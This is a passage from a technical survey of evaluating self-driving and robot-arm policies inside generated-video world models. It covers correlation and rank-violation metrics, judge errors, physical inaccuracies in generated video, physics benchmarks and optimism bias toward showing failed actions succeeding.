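A more practical trial used 300 difficult scenes in which one of two driving policies succeeded and the other failed. ReSim generated a video of each policy's plan, and a second network, trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults, rated the videos. Following the higher-rated plan scored 74.1 points on a driving benchmark, compared with 69.7 without the CARLA clips and about 47 for either policy alone. Always choosing the better plan would have scored 94.2.

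ReSim generates only the front view and takes two minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor to produce four seconds of video. In its videos, the car sometimes passes through a parapet. It learned about crashes largely from CARLA, so it may have learned CARLA's errors about them too.

### Published results and company claims

Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, defines a simulator as realistic if the system drives in it much as it would on the road in exactly the same situation. Simulators of this kind should be judged by this standard rather than by how real they look. Testing it requires matched pairs of real and simulated drives.

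The closest public test is by Basant and colleagues, but it compares OmniDreams with NuRec instead of with real drives. They ran four policies through 501 scenes in both simulators, and ranking the policies by number of incidents gave the same order in each. Three of the four were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two or one cameras, and most people would have guessed their order. The comparison also counted an incident only if the car was within four metres of its recorded route. NuRec is a fair stand-in for reality within that distance, but a generated simulator is supposed to be most useful beyond it. Nvidia has released the code and the model weights, so other groups can run harder tests.

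The evidence for GAIA-3 consists of Wayve's own claims, reported in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, that simulated tests closely mirror real driving results and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen fivefold. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether it fell from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. Waymo has published even less. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the company's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

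### What regulators require

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulator is credible. The assessment covers five properties: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and driving conditions being tested. The manufacturer must compare simulated with physical results, justify the accuracy it requires, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle rules, use the same five properties and combine simulation with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring of vehicles in service.

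Neither agreement between OmniDreams and NuRec nor a company's summary of its internal tests would meet the requirement for physical comparison. Manufacturers also have few established measures to choose from. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

Nvidia's simulations could be easier to assess because separate systems handle motion and images. Engineers can check AlpaSim's braking distances against a test track and its traffic against recorded traffic, then separately check whether a driving policy responds to OmniDreams's images as it does to real ones. When a single network generates both the traffic and the images, it is harder to tell which of them caused a wrong result.

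## Testing a robot policy inside generated video

Engineers can check motion and images separately with AlpaSim and OmniDreams, but they rarely can when they test robot arms in generated video. A single network usually generates both how a cup moves and how it looks, and no other program records where the cup is. The main check is to run the same policies from the same starting scenes on a real robot and compare the results.

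Real robot trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study of a policy called OpenVLA, in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. The paper adds that nobody can reset a physical scene exactly the same way each time. A simulator can start any number of policies from the same photograph.

### One run, from the opening images to the verdict

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) describes the whole loop. A run begins with photographs from three cameras (two fixed, one on the robot's wrist), an instruction, and the arm's joint angles. A control program passes these to the policy, which returns a batch of joint velocities and a gripper command. The program calculates where each joint would end up from the velocities, then uses the results to calculate the position of the hand. The world model receives that position and generates the next frames for all three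 cameras. The program then gives the new frames and joint angles to the policy, which issues its next commands.

After 30 simulated seconds, the run stops and a judge scores the video. The judge can be a person or a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input.

The joint angles in this loop come from the commands, not the picture. If the generated arm hits the side of the box, the reported angles keep changing, whereas a real arm's sensors would show that it had stalled. The test is therefore less realistic for a policy that relies on joint angles than for one that relies mostly on its cameras.

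Jeon and colleagues give the instruction only to the policy. GigaWorld-1 and *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), a simulator from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, also give the world model a description of the task. The video may then show the instructed outcome whatever the arm does, which is also a risk with the captions for Genie 4's robot.

### Eight policies in Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* remains one of the fullest comparisons of tests in generated video with tests on real hardware. The robot has two arms and four cameras, and the adapted Veo 2 generates all four views as tiles of one picture to keep them consistent. The policies were eight checkpoints (versions saved during development) of Gemini Robotics On-Device.

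They attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a grey box or a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The researchers varied the positions of the objects, the clutter, the backdrop and the wording of the instructions, some of which were misspelt or in Spanish. This gave 80 pairs of scene and instruction, and people scored each eight-second run. Including later tests in altered scenes, the study used more than 1,600 real trials.

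Choromanski and colleagues report that, in the ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the eight policies accurately and simulated success rose roughly in a straight line with real success. The real scores are somewhat noisy, however. With 80 trials, a policy with a true success rate of 50% will usually score between 39% and 61%, so 80 trials are too few to tell whether a simulator has correctly ranked two policies whose success rates differ by five points.

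### Two measures of agreement

Suppose engineers plot each policy's simulated success rate against its real one. The Pearson correlation *r* measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 for a perfect falling line. If policy *i* has real success rate *x*ᵢ and simulated success rate *y*ᵢ, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all policies, then

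*r* = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[ Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)² ]

The mean maximum rank violation measures how badly the simulator gets the order wrong. For each policy, find all the others that the simulator has placed on the wrong side of it, and take the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. If there are none, the value is zero. The measure is the average of these values over the *n* policies:

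MMRV = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| · *v*ᵢⱼ )

Here *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator ranks *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 0, and swapping two nearly equal policies raises the score only slightly.

Take three policies with real success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and simulated rates of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.2. The averages are 0.567 and 0.417, and the correlation is

*r* = 0.0817 / √(0.1267 × 0.0717) ≈ 0.86

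The simulator swaps the best two policies, whose real rates differ by 0.2. Each contributes 0.2 to the rank violation and the third contributes nothing, so the average is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13.

Despite the correlation of 0.86, a team that relied on this simulator would choose a policy that fails 40% of the time over one that fails 20%. Most of the correlation comes from the weak third policy. Adding a fourth policy that scores 0.1 in reality and 0.05 in simulation would raise *r* to 0.94, but the simulator would still rank the best two in the wrong order. A high correlation over a wide range of policies is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can tell the good ones apart.

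### Altered scenes

Choromanski and colleagues then edited the scenes by adding a coloured cloth as a new background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. An image-editing model altered the overhead photograph, and a separately trained version of Veo filled in the other three camera views. To check the predictions, the team rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables as closely as they could.

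For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that soft toys would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. The real trials broadly matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 and a rank violation of 0.06. Misordering a single pair of conditions whose real success rates differ by 12 points would produce that violation.

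However, the correlation covers only four kinds of change. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. The team also compared five policies under each change and found the closest agreement for backgrounds and toys. Every policy did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to rank.

### What the viewers learned

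The videos also showed why many attempts with unfamiliar objects failed. In one, the policy reached for a banana when the instruction named a pink brush. Engineers could not have told from a low success rate alone whether the gripper was bad at holding brushes or the policy was going to the wrong object. More practice at gripping brushes would not fix the second problem, but training on recordings with a wider variety of named objects might.

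Policies show similar faults in other simulators. In *WorldGym*, Yang reports that current policies struggle to tell object shapes apart and that misleading surfaces can distract them. Jeon and colleagues show the policy PaliGemma Fast choosing the wrong object both in RoboWorld and on the real robot.

Jeon and colleagues found that generated scenes are typically stable until contact, after which an object may fall apart or change shape. A viewer can therefore trust a video of an arm reaching for the wrong object more than one of a brush slipping out of the gripper, because the arm's mistake happens before it touches anything.

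### Hazards edited into the picture

For the safety tests, Choromanski and colleagues looked for scenes in which the danger depends on what the policy does. They left out requests such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without simulating anything. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, screened the remaining proposals. It kept a scene only if it contained a hazard, choosing a safe response required both the picture and the request, and something remained ambiguous, such as which of several bottles to pick up.

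In these tests, the simulated robot touched the hand beside the red block and closed the laptop on scissors. The real robot made the same mistakes when the team staged both scenes with props. Both hazards are favourable cases for a video simulator, because the hand and the scissors were simply in the way and the video mainly had to get the arm's path right.

The two replications show that this kind of search can find real faults, but the study gives examples instead of counts, so it is unclear how often the search raises a false alarm or misses a fault. A false alarm leads engineers to run one unnecessary trial with a dummy hand. A missed fault is harder to discover, because nobody has a reason to stage a real trial of a scene that looked safe in simulation.

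### Five other simulators

WorldGym generates many runs of a policy from one real photograph, scores each with a vision-language model, and averages the results. Yang reports that the resulting success rates correlate highly with real-world success rates, and that WorldGym ranks policies of different versions, sizes and training stages in the same order as real-world tests.

Ctrl-World has become a common baseline. Jeon and colleagues found that it generates 5.7 frames a second with four denoising steps, compared with 15.3 for RoboWorld. Ctrl-World's network relates each frame to later frames as well as earlier ones, so it can't reuse calculations from frames it has already generated. With 50 steps, its videos are about as close to real ones as RoboWorld's four-step videos, but they take much longer to generate.

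In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) train a separate model for each task on about 600 recordings, which one person can collect in roughly six hours. The model runs on a single consumer graphics card and stays stable for more than ten minutes, but its pictures are only 128 by 128 pixels.

The table lists the comparisons with published details. A dash means the study describes a strong correlation but gives no single figure for it.

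| Simulator | What it compared | Reference | Judge | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | one policy under four kinds of change | real two-armed robot | people | 0.86 |
| RoboWorld | eight policies | RoboArena, a leaderboard of real trials | GPT-4o | 0.989 |
| Interactive World Simulator | four types of policy at several stages of training | real robot, 20 starting set-ups per task | a score for each task, such as clips threaded with a rope | – |
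| Pelican-Sim | five checkpoints | RoboTwin, a conventional simulator | specially trained vision-language model | 0.994 |

Pelican-Sim has the highest correlation in the table, but its test involved no real robot. The model was trained partly on recordings from the RoboTwin simulator, and the result also depended on 1,000 further runs from the tasks being tested. This shows that a video model can imitate a conventional simulator closely enough to rank policies in it, which is easier than imitating a real kitchen.

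RoboWorld's test was harder because it covered environments outside the training data. Jeon and colleagues trained the model on DROID, then started it from photographs taken during RoboArena trials. They generated 4,186 runs in 100 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors, or about 86 seconds of processor time for each 30-second run. The Spearman correlation with the leaderboard, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, was 0.970. For comparison, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of eight gives 0.976. Agreement improved as they added runs, so a small trial would have made the same simulator look worse.

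Jeon and colleagues also edited the photographs to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility, and still found a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. This shows that the new surroundings barely changed the simulated ranking. But nobody ran the policies in real places like these, so if the real ranking would change there, this test would not reveal the simulator's error.

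Wang and colleagues drew their 20 starting set-ups from the kinds of scenes the simulator was trained on, so the strong correlations apply to familiar conditions. Twenty trials also leave a wide margin of error. If a policy succeeds in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 27% to 73%.

### Which video measures predict agreement

Real trials are scarce, so an automatic measure of video that could indicate whether a simulator is fit for testing policies would be useful. Ma and colleagues looked for one using the entries to a public competition. They joined 324,000 short generated segments, submitted by more than 100 teams, into complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments. Three people independently scored each episode from 0 to 3. An episode with the same outcome as the real run scored 2 if the video was poor and 3 if it was good. An episode with the wrong outcome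 scored 0 if the video was poor and 1 if it was good.

The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.88, was a measure of whether objects keep their appearance from frame to frame. A measure of whether the background stays the same had a correlation of −0.45, because a frozen picture scores very well on it despite not responding to any action. A vision-language model's ratings of the physical interaction were not useful either, with a correlation of −0.11.

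The scale complicates these findings because good-looking video gets an extra point whether or not the outcome is right, so measures of visual quality correlate with the score partly by construction. GigaWorld-1's headline improvement of 14.9% over the strongest general-purpose video model is in an average of six video measures, such as image quality and how well the arm follows its path, not in how often the simulator predicts the real outcome. Ma and colleagues did compare success rates on four tasks, including folding a paper box and pouring out fries, and GigaWorld-1's rates were closer to the real robot's than those of the competition entries.

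### Why a good ranking does not give a failure rate

Policies succeeded less often in Veo's simulations than in reality, in both ordinary and altered scenes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, policies scored slightly higher in simulation than on the robot on three of four tasks. Several of the competition entries that Ma and colleagues tested also overestimated success, because a video model may show a failing action succeeding. All three research teams nevertheless present their simulators as useful for comparing policies.

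A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still show too few failures, because neither the correlation *r* nor the rank violation depends on the absolute level of the scores. If *x* is the real success rate and the simulated rate is *y* = *a* + *bx*, then *r* is exactly 1 and the rank violation is exactly 0 for any *a* and any positive *b*. Suppose three policies really fail 1%, 5% and 10% of the time, and the simulator follows *y* = 0.9 + 0.1*x*. Their simulated failure rates are then 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, a tenth of the real ones.

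Engineers can try to correct for this by running some policies both in simulation and on the robot, estimating *a* and *b*, and converting a new policy's simulated score with *x* = (*y* − *a*) / *b*. The correction holds only where *a* and *b* stay the same. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, they varied with the task. Simulated scores were too high for tasks with mugs, ropes and piles of small pieces, but not for pushing a T-shaped block. A new policy may also fail in ways that the earlier policies did not, and the simulator may handle those failures differently.

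Even a small remaining error in the estimated success rate matters for a good policy. If the corrected rate is 97%, give or take two points, the policy may fail once in 100 attempts or once in 20. Wang and colleagues recommend using the simulator to select promising policies, which requires only a sound ranking. But an overseer deciding whether a robot may work beside people needs to know the failure rate.

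### The judge's errors and the simulator's

A simulated score can be wrong because the video is wrong or because the judge misread it. Let *R* be a policy's real success rate, *H* the share of its generated videos that careful human viewers mark as successes, and *J* the share that the automatic judge marks as successes. Then

*J* − *R* = (*J* − *H*) + (*H* − *R*)

The judge's errors in scoring the videos and the simulator's errors in generating them can cancel out. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time on a real robot, but the simulator makes objects vanish so often that only 40% of its videos show a success, a lenient judge may still report 60%. A team that compared only this final figure with the real success rate would conclude that both the simulator and the judge worked.

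People scored the videos in the Veo study, so the low success rates probably come from the simulator. Choromanski and colleagues list contact with small objects among its weaknesses. In RoboWorld, GPT-4o was the judge and appears to have been lenient. On about 100 runs that people also scored, it gave roughly one point more than they did on a scale from 0 to 5, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved. Equal leniency towards every policy would not change their ranking, but giving credit for an untouched scene favours a policy that hesitates over one that tries and fails.

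Jeon and colleagues also had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the runs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.944 with the leaderboard, instead of 0.989. The difference comes from the judge, not the simulator.

The scoring scale is meant to separate the policy's errors from the simulator's. A policy that approaches the right object without touching it gets 2 points. If the object disintegrates at the moment of contact, the policy gets 3, on the assumption that the simulator was at fault. The judge assesses progress from the fixed cameras and uses the wrist camera, where most of the visual faults appear, only to detect such breakdowns. When the judge gave only a verdict of success or failure, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922. When the judge also used the wrist camera to decide on success, it fell to 0.862. The partial credit is still a guess, because nobody knows whether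 the grip would have held if the object had stayed whole.

The scoring procedure has another weakness for safety work. The judge receives one frame per second and scores the run in two halves of 15 frames each, and the higher score is used for the whole run. If the robot puts the cup in the box in the first half and knocks it out in the second, the run still counts as a success. If the gripper brushes a hand for half a second, the contact may not appear in any frame.

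The judge in *Pelican-Sim 1.0* gives separate estimates of success and of whether the video is physically believable. Its developers trained it on runs from both RoboTwin and the world model, which people had marked for final success, progress and visual validity. When the robot has several possible actions, the system scores the generated video of each one as

*u* = *a* · [*q* + λ(1 − *q*)*p*]

where *q* is the judge's confidence that the task succeeded, *p* is the progress made, *a* is the validity of the video, and λ sets how much partial progress counts. With λ at 0.5, a video that appears to show complete success (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 1) but is barely believable (*a* = 0.2) scores 0.19. A believable video of a failure with some progress (*q* = 0.1, *p* = 0.4, *a* = 0.9) scores 0.25, so the robot would prefer the second action.

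That caution makes sense for choosing an action, but it would be unfair for grading policies. It would count the simulator's breakdowns against them, and a policy that handles objects more often will cause more breakdowns. Discarding the broken videos would not fully solve the problem, since the remaining runs would include too few with difficult contact. Reporting the share of broken videos next to the success rate would at least let an overseer see how much of the test was lost.

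A conventional simulator such as RoboTwin records where every object is, so engineers can measure the judge's error by comparing its verdicts on RoboTwin's images with the true outcomes. The judge may do worse on generated video, which contains faults that RoboTwin's images lack, so people still need to score a sample of generated runs.

Ma and colleagues compared their automatic judge's scores with people's scores on more than 5,000 generated videos. The scores matched exactly 87.8% of the time and were within one level of each other 99.2% of the time. A one-level difference can still matter, because the step from 1 to 2 on their scale separates runs with the wrong outcome from runs with the right one.

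## Physical errors in generated video

A judge who misread a generated run can correct the mistake by watching it again. If the physics in the video is wrong, watching again helps only when the error is visible.

### Mistakes a viewer can see

The most obvious errors concern which objects exist. In one run from *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, an object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. *MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows objects that change shape or vanish during robot tasks. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two small models a scene with three hanging objects, and both models merged the three into one. Solid objects can also pass through each other, as in a ReSim video where a car drives through a parapet.

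Wrong speeds are harder to spot. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) reports that generated objects fall as if gravity were weaker than on Earth. A cup takes 0.40 seconds to fall from a table 80 centimetres high. If the fall takes 0.57 seconds in a video, either gravity has half its real strength or the table is 1.6 metres high, and a viewer who doesn't know the table's height can't tell which. A robot that practised catching the cup in this video would reach for a real cup too late.

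Events can also happen in the wrong order, such as a domino toppling before its neighbour reaches it. Ctrl-World relates each frame in a batch to both earlier and later frames, so its design does not require a push to come before the movement it causes.

### Mistakes that look right

Suppose a robot lifts a 300-gram cup between two fingers, each pressing with a force of 4 newtons. The cup weighs about 2.9 newtons. Friction can support up to 2 × μ × 4 newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and cup. If μ is 0.40, the limit is 3.2 newtons and the cup rises with the gripper. If μ is 0.35, the limit is 2.8 newtons and the cup slips out.

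The opening photograph looks the same whether the grip will hold or slip, so a video of a secure grip can be wrong even if every frame is possible. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists friction, contact and material properties among the things that are hard to identify from vision alone.

Small differences in size cause similar errors. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes a ball that has to pass through a gap almost exactly its own size. When the difference is about one pixel, it is unclear from the image whether the ball fits, and the paper's model generated a believable video with the wrong outcome.

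### What the training loss leaves out

The flow-matching loss compares predicted numbers with the numbers in a real clip's latent. It has no term for the number of objects in the scene, their mass or their momentum, so a model can lower its loss without conserving any of these. *Phantom* (2026) hypothesizes that relying on next-frame prediction is the main reason video models break physical laws, and proposes a model that predicts physical quantities alongside the frames.

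Contact also occupies very little of a video. In a 256-by-256-pixel frame, a contact patch of 8 by 8 pixels covers one part in 1,024. If the contact lasts for two frames out of 48, it accounts for about one pixel in 25,000. A network can often lower its loss more by improving the grain of the table than by getting the grip right. Wang and colleagues warn that models that predict pixels may use capacity on texture and lighting. Engineers can give some regions more weight, as Li and colleagues do by weighting the foreground at 0.7 and the background at 0.3.

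### Models that copy similar examples

A model may also fit its training videos closely without learning the law that produced them. Kang and colleagues tested for this with a conventional 2D simulator, in which balls moved at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. They trained video models from scratch so no earlier training could affect the result. Each model received three frames, enough to calculate the balls' speed, and generated the rest. A program then measured the balls' velocities from the pixels.

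For constant motion, a model trained on three million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012 on new videos within the training range, close to the measuring program's own error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

Kang and colleagues concluded that the models copied similar training examples, matching them by colour first, then size, velocity and shape. A model trained only on slow and fast balls tended to make a medium-speed ball slow or fast. Another, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square, and in all 1,400 tests of this kind the colour stayed the same while the shape changed. If a robot simulator works this way, a cup sliding more slowly than any cup in the recordings might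 speed up for no reason.

Models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight kinds of object, four at a time, which gives 70 combinations, and held back ten for testing. As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of test videos that people marked as physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity. The 10% figure probably understates the errors, because a video with a believable but wrong outcome would have passed.

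### A lamp in an earthquake

Two years later, Li and colleagues got a better result with large models already trained on a wide range of video. They trained six of these further on 5,206 computer-rendered videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's motion and had to generate the lamp's. Before this training, none of them could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, the best one, Wan, misplaced the lamp horizontally by an average of 18.7 millimetres, less than one pixel, in 400 new cases. When the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking midway, Wan followed 60 of 63 changes accurately.

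They also tested a law that is easy to miss. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one:

*T*(θ) = *T*₀ (1 + θ²/16 + …)

*T*₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle, in radians. The period grows by 7.1% as θ increases from 10° to 60°. Wide swings were rare in the training videos, and this effect contributed only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement. Five of the six models still reproduced it when given two seconds of a correct simulated swing to continue. So a model may learn a law even when it is a tiny part of the training signal and the loss contains no physics. That counts against *Phantom*'s hypothesis, at least for smooth, repeated motion.

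Starting from a single picture was much harder. Given a picture of the lamp released at 60°, HunyuanVideo generated a video in which the lamp hung motionless in the air. A single picture shows position but not velocity, so the model had to infer that an object in an unfamiliar pose was about to move. Only Wan reproduced the longer period from one picture, in three of four sets of samples. A video that breaks a physical law is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned the law, because the model may have inferred the wrong starting state. A short opening clip might correct that.

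Brief impacts remained a problem even with the extra history. Li and colleagues trained a version of Wan on a block that rocks on a shaking floor and loses rotational speed each time it strikes. The generated block lost only 31% of the speed it should have lost. The encoder and decoder preserved the loss of speed when given the correct simulated videos, so compression was not the cause. Impacts are very short, as is a gripper's first touch on a cup. Li and colleagues suggest that this may make impacts harder to learn than the pendulum effect, which acts on every swing.

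Pretraining probably explains part of the difference from the earlier study. The two small models that merged three objects into one were not built on a pretrained video generator. They fitted familiar cases with about half of Wan's error, but the lamp lost its shape when they started from a single picture at a wide angle. Wan handled new shapes and scenes, and lamps whose effective length was 14% to 17% beyond the nearest training example. These are still modest extensions of one simple system. *Apple-π* (2026) finds that video models generally do worse when a scene involves several laws in sequence, because the result of one becomes the starting state for the next. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

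### How benchmarks score a video

Some benchmarks compare the generated video with a recording of the real event. For a benchmark called Physics-IQ, described in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles. A model receives the opening, as one frame or up to three seconds of video, and generates the next five seconds.

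Three of the four measures compare where motion occurs. Each divides the overlap between the real and generated motion by their combined extent. The first uses only location, the second compares the motion frame by frame, and the third accounts for how much motion occurs in each location. The fourth measure is the average squared difference between pixels. These measures detect different faults. For example, a lamp that swings too slowly sweeps the same arc as a real one, so it scores well on the first measure but badly on the second.

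Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark and found unclear text prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. In 59 they found motion that had nothing to do with the experiment. They corrected these and introduced a score for each video:

*s* = ¼ [ min(1, *r*ₑ/*v*ₑ) + Σₘ min(1, *v*ₘ/*r*ₘ) ]

Here *v*ₑ is the pixel error of the generated video, and *v*ₘ is each of its three overlaps with the real one. *r*ₑ and *r*ₘ are the same quantities for the second real take. Suppose the two real takes have overlaps of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, the generated video has overlaps of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.35, and its pixel error is four times that of the second take. The score is ¼ (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5), or about 36%. The changes to the benchmark reordered roughly four of the 15 pairs among six models, so small gaps on the original leaderboard deserve little weight.

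Other benchmarks have a person or a model judge the video without a recording to compare it with. *VideoPhy-2* (2025) provides an automatic rater and labels for violations of physical laws. In the version that *SPAR* (2026) uses, GPT-6 Sol gives each video one mark out of five for matching the prompt and another for physical common sense. A video counts as a success only if both marks are at least four, so a model can't make up for bad physics by following the prompt well. *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026) separately checks whether events happen in the right physical order. *PhysicsMind* (2026) uses measures suited to particular laws, such as the final position of a lever.

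### Scores in 2026

*StrucPhysVideo* (2026) compares 17 models on Physics-IQ Verified, using the leaderboard from 16 September 2026. Its own model ranks first, according to its developers' measurements. The table shows the leading results alongside scores on the original benchmark. The 2026 scores on the original benchmark are Nvidia's own figures, from *Cosmos 3* (2026). The two versions of the benchmark use different formulas, so their scores are not comparable.

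| Model | Benchmark | Opening | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrucPhysVideo, September 2026 | Verified | one image | 45.5% |
| Cosmos3-Super, June 2026 | Verified | one image | 42.7% |
| MiniMax H3 Max, the best closed model | Verified | one image | 36.2% |
| Cosmos3-Super, June 2026 | original | video | 59.7% |
| Cosmos3-Super, June 2026 | original | one image | 43.8% |
| best model in January 2025 | original | image or video | 29.5% |

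Scores have risen well above the original ones since 2025. Cosmos3-Super also scored 16 points higher when given a clip instead of one image, which fits the finding that models often misjudge motion from a single picture. Nvidia raised the one-image score further, to 48.9%, by generating several videos for each scene and using another model to select the most plausible.

A score of 45.5% is an average degree of resemblance, not the share of videos that are correct. A video can get a fair score for motion in the right area even if the dominoes beyond the duck fall when they should stay up.

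*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) scores objects, actions and physics separately, which shows more clearly where models fail. Sora 2 scored 0.95 for objects, 0.75 for actions and 0.69 for physics. Veo 3 showed a similar pattern, and Cosmos 2.5 scored 0.93 for objects but 0.46 for physics. All three models are older than those in the table's 2026 rows.

### Better pictures, worse predictions

Li and colleagues found that models ranked differently on appearance than on motion. HunyuanVideo and Cosmos did better than Wan on a standard measure of how different two images look, but they misplaced the hanging object by 22.3 and 24.9 millimetres, compared with 18.7 for Wan.

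MiraBench shows a similar split between visual quality and physical accuracy in robot videos. In its pilot study, trained annotators rated DreamDojo-14B higher than Happy Horse for visual quality (2.83 against 2.24), but objects kept their shape in only 37% of DreamDojo-14B's videos, compared with 90% of Happy Horse's. The two measures came from different sets of clips, so the contrast is only suggestive. In the main evaluation of 12 model configurations, Yang and colleagues found that visual quality poorly predicted whether a video followed the robot's action, and that larger models did not reliably follow actions better. Many models also showed actions succeeding when they should have failed.

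An overseer needs to compare how good a simulator looks with how well it predicts real trials. After Ctrl-World was retrained, most viewers preferred its new videos, but its success rates tracked real ones only slightly better than before. Good predictions also don't require good pictures. Wang and colleagues point out that a compact latent model can support efficient control while hiding the physical structure that an inspector would want to see.

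### What people and automatic judges notice

Many evaluations use people's verdicts to check an automatic judge. This measures how often the judge agrees with people, but not how often people are wrong. A better test would show viewers videos with errors of known size, such as a pendulum that swings slightly too fast. A hanging lamp with an effective length of one metre takes about 0.14 seconds longer to complete a swing at 60° than at small angles. If a generated video left out this difference, each swing would be three to four frames too short at 24 frames a second. Few viewers would notice that in one swing, but after seven or eight swings the generated lamp would be on the opposite side from the real one.

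The MiraBench pilot suggests that viewers' judgments depend on what they are asked. Annotators judged 93% of one set of DreamDojo-14B's videos physically plausible. On another set, with separate questions about shape, size, material and background, the average pass rate was 42%. The clips differed, and another model, Wan2.1, showed the reverse pattern, so the questions can't explain the whole gap. Still, a viewer asked whether a cup stayed the same size is less likely to overlook that it shrank.

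Vision-language models were unreliable at judging physical interaction in the GigaWorld-1 study. Yang and colleagues instead rely mainly on measurement to test whether videos follow the laws of motion. A program tracks an object and checks whether it accelerates steadily as it falls and whether its bounces get smaller. A vision-language model contributes only 10% of the laws-of-motion score.

An overseer can look for physical errors by tracking objects in the video and comparing their speeds with those in real recordings. If an object appears from nowhere, the rest of the run is poor evidence about the policy, which has been reacting to a scene that could not exist. Even when a video has no visible errors, engineers can't tell from it whether a 300-gram cup will slip from the robot's fingers. They have to measure the friction between the cup and the fingers or have a real gripper lift the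 cup.

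## Failed actions that the model shows succeeding

Many robot world models err towards success when they have to guess a physical detail, such as the friction between a gripper and a cup. For example, the robot releases a cup halfway to the box, but in the generated video the cup lands inside. Yang and colleagues call this *optimism bias* and measure it as the share of failing actions whose video shows the task succeeding. The bias isn't universal, since policies succeeded less often in Veo than on the real robot. In a safety test, wrongly showing success is more dangerous than wrongly showing failure, because it hides the failures that an overseer is looking for.

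### How recordings of success cause it

Most robot recordings show people demonstrating a task successfully, and researchers often filter out the failed attempts. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such data behaves as if it multiplied two factors:

*p*(*V* | *o*, *a*) ∝ *p*₁(*V* | *o*) · *p*₂(*V* | *o*, *a*)

The first factor reflects what usually follows from the opening image *o*, and the second reflects how the actions *a* change it. Suppose success is 19 times as likely as failure in recordings that start with a cup and a box, and the second factor favors failure by four to one when the gripper opens early. The odds of success are then 19 to 4, so about five videos in six show the cup in the box, even though the model accounts for the early release.

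In a more extreme case, the second factor barely varies with the action. The model might then show every grip succeeding, which looks optimistic, or every grip failing, which looks cautious. In both cases, its output doesn't distinguish a good grip from a bad one.

### What one action per situation cannot teach

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, show why ordinary recordings allow a model to ignore actions. Suppose that in each recorded situation *x* the robot took a single action, π(*x*). Let *f*(*x*, *a*) be any predictor of success, and define a second predictor that uses only the situation:

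*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, π(*x*))

*h* and *f* make the same prediction on every recording, so they have the same training loss. The recordings therefore can't show whether a model has learned how grips work or just that scenes with a cup and a box end in success.

This changes if the data contain two actions from the same situation, one that succeeded and one that failed. A predictor that ignores the action has to give both the same probability. Its best choice is one half, and its logistic loss on the pair is then 2 log 2, or about 1.39. If a predictor's log-odds of success for the two actions differ by Δ, the loss can fall to

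2 log(1 + e^(−Δ/2))

which is about 0.25 when Δ is 4. Ignoring the action now has a cost.

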